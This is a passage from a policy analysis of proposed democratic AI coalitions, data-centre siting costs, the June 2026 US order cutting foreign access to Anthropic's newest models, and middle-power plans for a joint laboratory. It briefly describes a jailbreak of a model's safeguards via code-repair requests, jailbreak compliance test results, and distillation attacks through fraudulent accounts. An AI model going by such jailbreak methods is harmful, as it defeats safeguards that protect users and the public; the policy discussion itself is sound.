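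India has instead offered foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an eligible 100-megawatt site could save more than $500 million, about as much as it would gain by opening a year earlier. But the Indian treasury would lose that revenue, whereas faster grid connections would also help factories and households.

### A loose coalition

The coalition itself would be "a loose network of partners", with no formal international structure. Different groups of democracies would take on different tasks:

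- **Investment.** Members would give allied AI projects a fast track through the national bodies that screen foreign investment.
- **Supply chains.** Countries with strong demand for critical minerals, such as India, Japan and the United States, would guarantee purchases, while South Korea could offer finance and technical help.
- **Safety and security.** Countries with well-resourced institutes would research the dangers of frontier models and the safeguards against them.
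- **Rules for developers.** Members would adopt common standards for transparency, outside testing and incident reporting, and might recognise one another's safety tests.
- **Chips.** An export framework could favour members, as the diffusion rule did, but Washington would negotiate it with allies.

India was among the countries the diffusion rule capped at the equivalent of about 22,000 Blackwell chips by 2027. At Abilene's density, one 100-megawatt data centre would hold nearly 50,000. Carnegie's coalition would rely on India for much of its electricity, so a new framework would have to treat India far better than the diffusion rule did.

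O'Keefe and Belfield had proposed making access to chips conditional on safety rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put control of the supply chain first and expect that control to make joint governance easier later, if governments choose to pursue it. They do not specify which incidents a developer would report, or to whom.

The financial model does not show that countries would gain from forming a coalition. It treats them as competitors for the same investment, so if Canada cuts its waiting time, some of its gain may come at Finland's expense. Each country can also reform its grid without an ally's help. The fast track for investment requires cooperation, but the model covers projects only after they have their major permits, so it cannot show how much time the fast track would save.

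The case for acting together rests on other evidence. Some customers need a data centre nearby because their systems must respond quickly, and some countries' laws require certain data to stay within their borders. The United States is also short of power, as Egan had argued for CNAS a year earlier. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and well over China's total. But homes and factories already use most of that electricity, so these totals don't show how much is available for data centres.

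### The Atlantic Council's allied stack

Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, the Atlantic Council commission's chapter, thought other countries had good reason to fear that an all-American AI system would leave them dependent, and that Washington might use a "kill switch" to win a diplomatic dispute. They proposed an "allied AI stack" that would include other countries' chip factories, memory chips, minerals and open-source models alongside American products.

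They would have the United States and its partners write safety and security standards together, make them a condition of the export framework, and back them with technical controls that each side could verify. This is closer to the bargain of 2024 than Carnegie's plan is, because a product would have to meet a shared standard to qualify, but the conditions would not apply to a country's laws.

Scott and Pan were also more specific about sharing information. Countries that regularly test advanced models, such as the United States and Britain, would give their results to others. Members would exchange findings about risks and vulnerabilities in real time and follow common rules for security and incident response. This would help the smaller members of the international testing network most.

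Scott and Pan recommended that Washington respond to concerns about a kill switch by stressing its reliability, agreeing contingency plans with allies and giving "better assurances" that services would continue. Assurances from one administration may not bind the next, and may not last even under the same one. The chapter came out on 1 June, and that same month the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues called worries about American reliability "understandable" but considered American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. That may be true, but such dependence also makes the worry hard to remove. The Atlantic Council commission's main report acknowledged that questions about interdependence, mutual defence and the role of companies were still open.

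### What a democracy test would cost

In the basic case, a company that built in the United States instead of the Emirates would give up about 3.5 per cent of the data centre's value, or $350 million on a $10 billion data centre. Finland, Canada and India each come within about 5.5 per cent of the American figure, so choosing one of them over the Emirates would cost at most about 9 per cent. Even a short war in the Gulf would remove the Emirates' advantage over the United States. A democracy test is therefore fairly cheap if companies can build in the best-placed democracies, but building in Germany would cost much more.

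Phillips-Robins and colleagues want most of the world's AI infrastructure to stay in democracies, but they do not propose a strict test, and they want the United States to keep working with the Gulf states without depending on them. They cite the monarchies' ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. They also doubt that the region could supply enough electricity, since its six monarchies together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

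Proponents also make a safety argument. Authoritarian governments suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before and after the Chernobyl disaster, so they might hide dangerous failures in AI. A clear democratic lead would also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. The concern about hidden failures applies mainly to whoever develops a model. If an American company trains a model in Texas and runs copies in Abu Dhabi, its own engineers will usually be the first to learn of a fault. Location still matters because the Emirati government could misuse the model or seize the hardware.

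### What hosting gives a host

Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a host country does not automatically control the models in its data centres. An American company may run the site, and a local copy of a model will fall behind if the developer stops updating it. They think hosting still helps, because a government can tax the operator, inspect the building, require local partners and keep certain data in the country. A company that has spent billions in a country is also easier to bargain with than one that serves it from abroad. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggested that energy may give middle powers more leverage than anything else AI needs.

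Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, measured how often foreign companies operate data centres, using 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, and 56 per cent of the value of projects for AI. Domestic companies operated 11 per cent of the total value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent, so the American and domestic shares could both be higher.

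A government can claim legal authority over its companies abroad as well as over buildings on its own soil. American law, for example, can require an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores in another country. Richardson and colleagues calculated that the US government may have a legal hold on about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They started with an estimate that 54 per cent is in the United States and added 48 per cent of the remainder (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The figure is rough, because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power and the data on China are poor. But it suggests that Washington would give up little authority by letting its companies build in allied countries, and that the allies would gain less authority than the word "sovereign" implies.

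The Carnegie report makes a bolder claim for hosting, comparing a bloc of hosts to OPEC, the group of oil exporters. It suggests that even a single-digit share of the world's computing power could do real harm if the hosts could credibly take it offline. Leicht, also at Carnegie, had examined this idea in *Datacenter Delusions* in 2025. He thought a country would need roughly 5 per cent of world supply, the share of a major oil power. The Emirates might reach 5 to 10 per cent if everything went well, while the EU's gigafactories and France's larger plans would together come to about 2 per cent. Leicht thought most middle powers were building without a clear purpose. Their projects were too small to win a useful share of the market, and few came with special security measures, plans for ambitious training or estimates of how much computing the country would need.

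The OPEC comparison is also awkward for a US-led coalition. American companies would own many of the data centres and depend on them to serve customers, so they would be among the first to suffer if a host country switched one off. A host might want the power to do so because it does not trust Washington.

A contract might serve the host country better. In an interview that Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 19 June 2026, Leicht proposed "compute-for-access", in which a country would help an AI company build a large data centre quickly and the company would guarantee to sell the same models there as in the United States. If the US government later tried to restrict access, the company would have a reason to lobby against the restriction. Leicht said that no existing deal contained such a guarantee, and that the guarantee would not cover models the government considered too dangerous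 for general sale.

Leicht thinks companies would want the data centre within about 18 to 24 months. Carnegie estimates that only the United Arab Emirates and the United States build that fast on average. The democracies that most need such a guarantee would therefore have to build faster before they could bargain for it.

### Voters and the fast lane

In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues called opposition to data centres "a genuine political groundswell that cannot be wished away". They thought broad bans were unlikely, and advised companies to invest in host communities and deal with pollution. They also hoped that building in several countries would ease the backlash, since no country's citizens would feel they were carrying the whole burden.

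In November, American voters decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that voters in the ten states involved were worried about electricity costs and local control.

The results in Texas matter most for the Carnegie model, whose American timeline assumes a state about as welcoming as Texas. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reported that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. If Texas ended its tax breaks and projects there took a year longer, a typical site would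 lose about $880 million by the model's figures, nearly 9 per cent of its value. The delay alone would put the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, as well as the Emirates.

This strengthens the argument that the United States needs partners, but voters and planning laws can obstruct projects in those countries too. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 27 per cent of projects in Ireland and 25 per cent in both France and the Netherlands, compared with 12 per cent across all the countries studied. Environmental rules were a recurring cause in the Netherlands. The Emirates top the ranking partly because they can ignore such objections.

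Fast lanes with conditions are the most promising answer in the Carnegie report. A developer that pays for its own power plant and grid connection gives residents less reason to fear higher bills. The developer can afford this because opening a site a year sooner gains it more than $500 million. But residents who object to the noise, the land use or AI itself may still vote against the site, and a government that overrode them to keep pace with the Emirates would weaken its own case for building in democracies.

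## Access to frontier models becomes an alliance question, June 2026 onward

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls lasted eighteen days. Most earlier alliance proposals were about sharing or rationing chips, but allied governments now also wanted to know whether they could rely on access to the models. Within weeks, the heads of the leading American AI companies had proposed international bodies that might settle the terms of that access.

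### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

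The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It admitted that no developer could yet prevent all jailbreaks, and argued that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. Officials had presented their evidence to the company only verbally, so outsiders have little basis for judging who was right.

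The Commerce Department acted under its export control powers. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if both people are in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the department's action the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. RUSI's commentary refers to concern about "emerging and foundational technologies", a category in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but Anthropic's statement mentions only "national security authorities".

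The order was also broader than the diffusion rule of January 2025, which had restricted the transfer of model weights but let foreign customers use the models over the internet. The change mattered more to allies than to China, whose AI developers, according to Anthropic, already needed fraudulent accounts to use American models.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, a few days after giving partial permission for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*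 (2026) pointed out that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

### How allies reacted

G7 leaders began a summit in the French resort of Évian-les-Bains three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the unequal treatment. Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron, the host, thought it was good that the US government recognised the danger of frontier models but called its response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

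Macron also appealed to American self-interest, warning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared a sudden shutdown (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The Trump administration had been trying since 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, and buyers would now have to consider what would happen if part of a package stopped working.

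The European Union was more cautious in public and lobbied for Europe to count as a trusted partner. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would gain if Europe had the best models, because they used each other's technology and their financial systems were connected. Mythos is especially good at finding flaws in software, and no European bank had access to it in mid-June. If criminals used a similar model to attack a bank in Frankfurt, American banks could suffer too. But giving more organisations access to Mythos would also create more opportunities for misuse.

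Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help control such technologies and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Britain's experience showed that joint testing gave an ally little influence. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, alongside the US government and private testers. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of tasks. British users still lost access to the model at the same time as everyone else.

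### Amodei's terms for a coalition

Amodei had published a new plan for a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in the week of Fable's release, before the order. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the dangers of AI had become clear enough for binding rules. Under its plan, independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed.

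Anthropic supported the government's power to block models but objected to how the government had just used it. The company said such decisions should come from a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic published a detailed draft of the rules with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would apply to companies that trained models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of Belfield's threshold, and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic expected dangerous models to become cheaper to train, so it wanted to eventually replace the calculation threshold with one based on what models could do.

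Amodei's coalition would coordinate such rules between countries. Its members would also:

- Share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.
- Spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by harmonising the approval of new drugs, and help bring them to developing countries.
- Defend one another against adversaries' AI, and ensure they had enough cyberdefences, drones and computing power for classified work.
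- Reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.
- Coordinate economic policy if AI caused unemployment that spread across borders.

Few of the plans since 2019 had included a promise of mutual defence. Amodei justified including one by comparing a country without powerful AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a coalition that shared only chips and safety standards would leave its weaker members exposed.

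Amodei's new plan requires more of its members than his 2024 "entente", in which countries would receive the benefits of AI in return for political support. Members would now have to meet standards on safety and repression, which brings Amodei closer to O'Keefe and Belfield. The plan also partly addresses Tegmark's criticism that the entente was a delusion, because governments would at least have the power to stop an unsafe model.

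Amodei would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit other countries willing to meet the standards. He wanted the advantages of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow steadily until, ideally, the whole world had joined. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

The United States would not currently qualify under the safeguards Amodei describes. They include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement and an end to government purchases of data from private brokers for mass surveillance. He says American law still allows such purchases. He does not explain who would decide whether a country had met the standards. That decision would be awkward if the United States, which has most of the chips, were the first country to fail.

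He also wrote nothing in the essay about guaranteeing members access to models. Free trade in chips would not have helped a British or Japanese company on 12 June. Five days after the order, he met the G7 leaders and added "structured access" to frontier models to his list of areas for cooperation.

### A lead of one to two years

In May, Anthropic had explained why it thought democracies needed a large lead over China. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States and its allies tighten chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, they leave loopholes in the controls open, Chinese developers stay only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries much as Huawei's equipment did.

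Anthropic argued that a close race would make both sides less careful, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also worried about China's safety record. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's CAISI, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

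The company wanted tighter controls on chipmaking machines, smuggling and foreign data centres. It also wanted a crackdown on what it calls "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a better model's answers and trains its own model on them. Its third request, for more exports of American AI, is in tension with Amodei's complaint in June that people treated AI as a matter of trade policy and aimed to spread America's "technology stack" around the world.

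Anthropic cited a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its controls. A rough calculation shows what that would be worth. Suppose each side puts the same share of its computing power into its best model, and the Chinese side catches up only by training more efficiently. It needs an elevenfold improvement. The low and high estimates of yearly progress that Barnett cited give very different answers:

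- At 3 times a year, an elevenfold improvement takes about 26 months (log 11 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.2 years).
- At 60 times a year, it takes about 7 months (log 11 ÷ log 60 ≈ 0.6 years).

Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months holds only if efficiency improves about 3.3 to 11 times a year, in the lower part of Barnett's range. The calculation also leaves out growth in China's computing power, which would shorten the lead, and the use of AI to do AI research, which Anthropic expects to lengthen it. A lead of a year or more is therefore possible, but chip controls alone may not be enough to secure it.

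Anthropic also expected Chinese companies to keep more of their best models private. Two months later, Moonshot announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models so far.

Allies would gain security from this lead but little independence. In the better future Anthropic describes, every leading AI developer is American, while the allies supply chips and machines and adopt American models.

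### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June, about a dozen technology executives joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch on the last day of the summit. President Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Executives also came from smaller companies, including Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India.

The press could not attend, so the main accounts come from participants and people briefed on the discussion. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, drawing on CNBC's reporting, says Amodei and Hassabis asked Washington to lead a coalition that would shape international AI rules. Amodei also proposed trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and cooperation against cyber attacks and bioterrorism. According to Axios' *New global order*, he urged the leaders to "resist the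 temptation to splinter", and Hassabis called for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

Altman proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse the capabilities and risks of AI, and help governments cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, connected the forum to the dispute over Fable, saying in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* that agreeing on standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Researchers in 2024 had proposed offering countries chips in return for accepting safety rules, and Lehane was suggesting a similar exchange for models.

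Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to two of CNBC's unnamed sources. His office did not immediately comment. Agreeing that Washington could lead did not commit Canada to joining, and Canada had so far been only an observer in Pax Silica.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the consensus at the lunch was "we need something". He wanted the G7 to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, so that the choice was not only between America and China. A US-led standards body would do little to achieve that unless it also helped companies like Cohere.

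Trump called the meeting "excellent", but it produced no binding commitments. In their statement that day, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to look into the effects of frontier models. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders also agreed to share data and impartial evaluations, and to develop common ways of assessing AI. Newswav reported in *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* that they reached no joint declaration on access to the models.

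Macron announced that several democracies would build their own platform for defining standards. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that ministers would meet in September to shape it. On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organisation open to every country.

### How Altman's forum differs from Amodei's coalition

Altman published a revised proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes its main terms. The forum was now "US-led", and its standards were "accepted" instead of "globally accepted". The forum proposed at Évian was a place for nations to cooperate. The revised version would also control access to the technology, making it available to "nations and companies that participate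 and follow the rules".

| | Amodei's coalition | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|
| China | An adversary to deny chips, though it could in principle join by meeting the standards | Rivals can govern a dangerous technology together, as in the IAEA |
| Pressure on outsiders | No chips or chipmaking machines, and a defence pact among members | No access to the technology through the forum |
| Membership | Aligned democracies first, then other states that meet the standards | Nations and companies that take part and follow the rules |
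| Conditions | Safety rules, export controls and limits on repression | Common standards for AI |

Altman's version would be easier for most governments to accept, because they would not have to join a defence pact or change how they police their citizens. It is also less clear about whether China could join. Altman cited the IAEA, which operated while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals, but in June Lehane had described the forum as a place for "the different democratic countries". A forum that included China might hear about accidents in Chinese laboratories. One that gave China access to the best American models would face strong opposition in Washington.

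Altman hoped the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race. SiliconANGLE noted that inspectors cannot easily see what a company is training inside a data centre. It also cited Brookings analysts, who thought the G7 should accept the industry's help in setting standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

Both proposals also depend on a promise that only the US government can make. A country could follow every rule and still lose access if the Commerce Department sent another letter. To prevent that, Washington would have to limit its power to cut off members, perhaps by giving notice, consulting them or accepting court review. Neither man asked for such a guarantee. Both companies would benefit if foreign customers felt safer buying their models, so the commercial motive that critics saw in their 2024 proposals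 applies here too.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

The most practical idea at Évian, which came from diplomats, was to exempt a limited number of trusted partners, either countries or companies, from the ban on foreign users. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that delegates had discussed it with American officials, mainly Lutnick, at the opening dinner. Macron expected progress within weeks.

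Two weeks later the US government lifted the ban, which made an exemption unnecessary. But access to the strongest models remained unequal. Anthropic still offered Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems, and had said it would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 1 July the European Commission was still negotiating to join and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

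In Washington, "trusted partners" also meant recipients of early access to new models. An executive order in early June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, and allowed it to share that access with "trusted partners" it selected, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, as Combs reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

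By September the trusted-partner programme was a list of companies that received models before the public did. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described it as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had completed its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Foreign companies seeking early access therefore could not read the rules for getting it. As of early December, the scheme for allied countries that diplomats had discussed at Évian does not appear to have launched publicly.

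Even Britain, which had tested American models since 2024, found its access uncertain. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed this request by 11 October. Britain regained early access within weeks, but the episode showed that the arrangement depended on the White House as well as the companies.

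### The objection from exclusion

The day after the order, Jordan Ryan published the most developed criticism of Amodei's plan, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan welcomed the call for binding rules but thought a closed group of states could not manage the dangers Amodei described, because a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition.

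Ryan argued that any system for managing such risks needs verification and legitimacy. Inspectors have to see where the dangers are, including in countries the coalition distrusts. People are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. A coalition of democracies would struggle with both, and would weaken its own claim to authority by asking others to obey rules they had no part in making. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with an epidemic.

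Ryan wanted the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major advance. The countries most at risk would have a central role in setting standards, and a body with more members than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Amodei's essay partly answers this criticism. He would admit any state that met the standards, so exclusion need not be permanent, and he hoped the whole world would join. Ryan considered this a distant aspiration. Latecomers would still join under rules that others had already written. Critics of the T-12 had made a similar complaint in 2020 on behalf of Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

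The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ryan cites, partly supports each side. China and France did not join until 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect, so an agreement can start without important countries and still become nearly universal. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty together, and an AI agreement that followed this pattern would need China from the beginning.

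Ryan's alternative also depends on Washington, because a UN body could hardly restrict American models without the US government's cooperation. That government showed in June that it preferred to act alone, and Ryan recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons, after a decade of work. UN negotiations can also take much longer than the year or two within which Amodei thinks powerful AI may arrive.

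The objection matters more for some of the coalition's tasks than for others. Export controls do not need the consent of the countries they target. Safety rules for American companies would cover most of the world's strongest models, whoever else joined. But the coalition would need help from outsiders to trace an outbreak, learn of an accident in a Chinese laboratory or stop criminals from using a downloaded model in a country with no AI rules.

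### The charge of Cold War thinking

The Decoder described Amodei's plan as "Cold War logic in AI clothing", an alliance of like-minded democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. The description is fair, because Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, wants members to defend one another, and hopes to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. In 2024 he had hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

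The comparison alone does not make the plan wrong. During the Cold War, Western governments controlled exports to the Soviet Union and still signed arms control treaties with it. Amodei can also point out that his coalition would be open to former adversaries.

That offer means little to China, though. Anthropic says in its own May paper that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents and ethnic minorities. To meet the coalition's standards, the party would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power. The Emirates might accept limits on surveillance in return for chips, but Chinese leaders would probably see the same condition as a demand for regime change.

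Anthropic does not want all cooperation to wait for that. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and argues that they would go best if the United States had a large lead, because Washington would then have more influence. Chinese leaders might see such talks as a way to keep them behind. The American and Chinese governments agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the launch of nuclear weapons, and neither had to accept the other's lead in AI or change its political system to do so.

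## Plans for middle powers to cooperate without American leadership, 2025 to 2026

Amodei's coalition and Altman's forum would both leave the United States mainly in control of who may use the best models. Some researchers had already started planning an alliance without it. In November 2025, seven months before Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, a group of 29 researchers proposed that middle powers train frontier models together. Middle powers are countries with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. Other analysts want these countries to use what they supply to the chip industry as leverage, or to negotiate guaranteed access to American models.

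### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) put America's share of the world's AI computing power at three-quarters, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips. The other six members of the G7 together had the equivalent of 79,000, about a fourteenth as much.

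The group, which includes the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argued that a country unable to build frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government may gain access to sensitive data, hold back the best models or cut off the service. If it avoids them, its companies and armed forces may fall behind those that use them. Public services are especially exposed because citizens cannot switch to a different tax office the way a company can switch software suppliers.

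Open-weight models seem to offer middle powers an alternative to relying on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues thought they would become a less reliable option, partly because security agencies would press developers to stop releasing models that could help make weapons. That had not happened in China by July 2026, when Moonshot announced that it would release Kimi K3.

### A joint laboratory

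The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. Abecassis and colleagues therefore wanted countries to share the cost of training. They projected that the leading training run of 2028 would cost $6.6 billion, or $660 million each for ten equal partners.

The partnership would have a few core sites where leading researchers could work together, and would draw on data centres in other member countries. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for rights to use the models. Governments would supervise the laboratory but leave daily decisions to its managers, because the need for consensus had slowed earlier international projects. Precedents include the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. The group also thought a laboratory with many owners would be less likely to withhold its models, since the owners would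 have different interests.

To show that the partnership could find staff, the group examined the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers and found that 87 came from, or worked in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes people who moved to California years ago and people from countries that might never join. Citations also measure only the influence of published work, and frontier companies keep many of their current methods secret.

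### The price in 2026

Abecassis and colleagues believed that existing and planned data centres in Europe and other middle powers could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

The plans relied on Europe having five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. The European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites, and the first should start operating around mid-2028, according to Brookings. Five sites of the minimum size would hold 500,000 chips and draw roughly a gigawatt, about as much as one of the largest AI data centres of 2026.

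The cost projections also look low. Abecassis and colleagues projected that hardware for the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, but warned that the method behind such figures was unreliable. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Five months' rent at that rate would exceed the projected hardware cost for 2026.

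Leicht priced a whole project and arrived at about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as subsidised electricity for industry | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies, or the useful parts of them | $25 billion |
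| Rented chips and converted public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht admits to not being an expert on chips or data centres, and claims only that the total is the right order of magnitude. Some details are imprecise. The staff budget is $10 billion, for example, but 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. An error of that size hardly affects the total.

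By the blueprint's figures, buying the leading cluster and paying for one leading training run in every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost a partnership about $51 billion, a tenth of Leicht's total. Most of the difference arises because developers need far more computing power for experiments, further training and the AI agents that now write much of their code than for the run that produces the finished model.

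The feasibility claim is therefore reasonable for a single model that performs well at release, but much weaker for a laboratory that has to match American companies year after year. Brookings reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026. Much of that will go toward serving customers, which a new laboratory could delay for a while, but the companies also use revenue from those customers to pay for their next models.

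### Building together

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* days after the June order and intended it to be read either as a plan or as proof that the plan was hopeless. The project makes sense only if frontier models are decisively better than cheaper ones and the United States cannot be relied on to supply them; otherwise, buying models is cheaper.

Leicht expected the founding members to be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, but might not be reliable members because they depend on American security guarantees. The laboratory would work like a private company, with about seven founders and 3,000 technical staff. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with it. The members would own the laboratory, as European governments did with Airbus, and might sell some of their shares later.

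The first danger is that Washington could stop Nvidia from selling the project chips. Abecassis and colleagues addressed this in a note, saying their plan assumed continued access to hardware sold mostly by American companies. Leicht considered this the hardest part of obtaining compute. The project would also have to hire people from the leading American laboratories, who would bring methods they had learned there, and rent American coding agents until it had its own. American companies could refuse to supply the agents, and each recruit will know less as the companies divide their research into more secretive teams.

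A member might also leave. Washington could, for instance, offer Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls to stay out or withdraw. Leicht would make members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. This would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make joining harder, particularly for a government facing an election within the four years, because voters who fear AI may not want their taxes spent on improving it.

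The two plans differ on what a failed attempt would be worth. Abecassis and colleagues said the investment was "not all-or-nothing", because even a laboratory that fell short would train researchers, collect useful data and help governments use AI. But they conceded that only a model competitive with the best would free members from dependency. For that reason, Leicht considers a smaller project a waste, arguing that a laboratory a few months behind will not help if Washington restricts access to the best models, and that countries can import those models if it doesn't.

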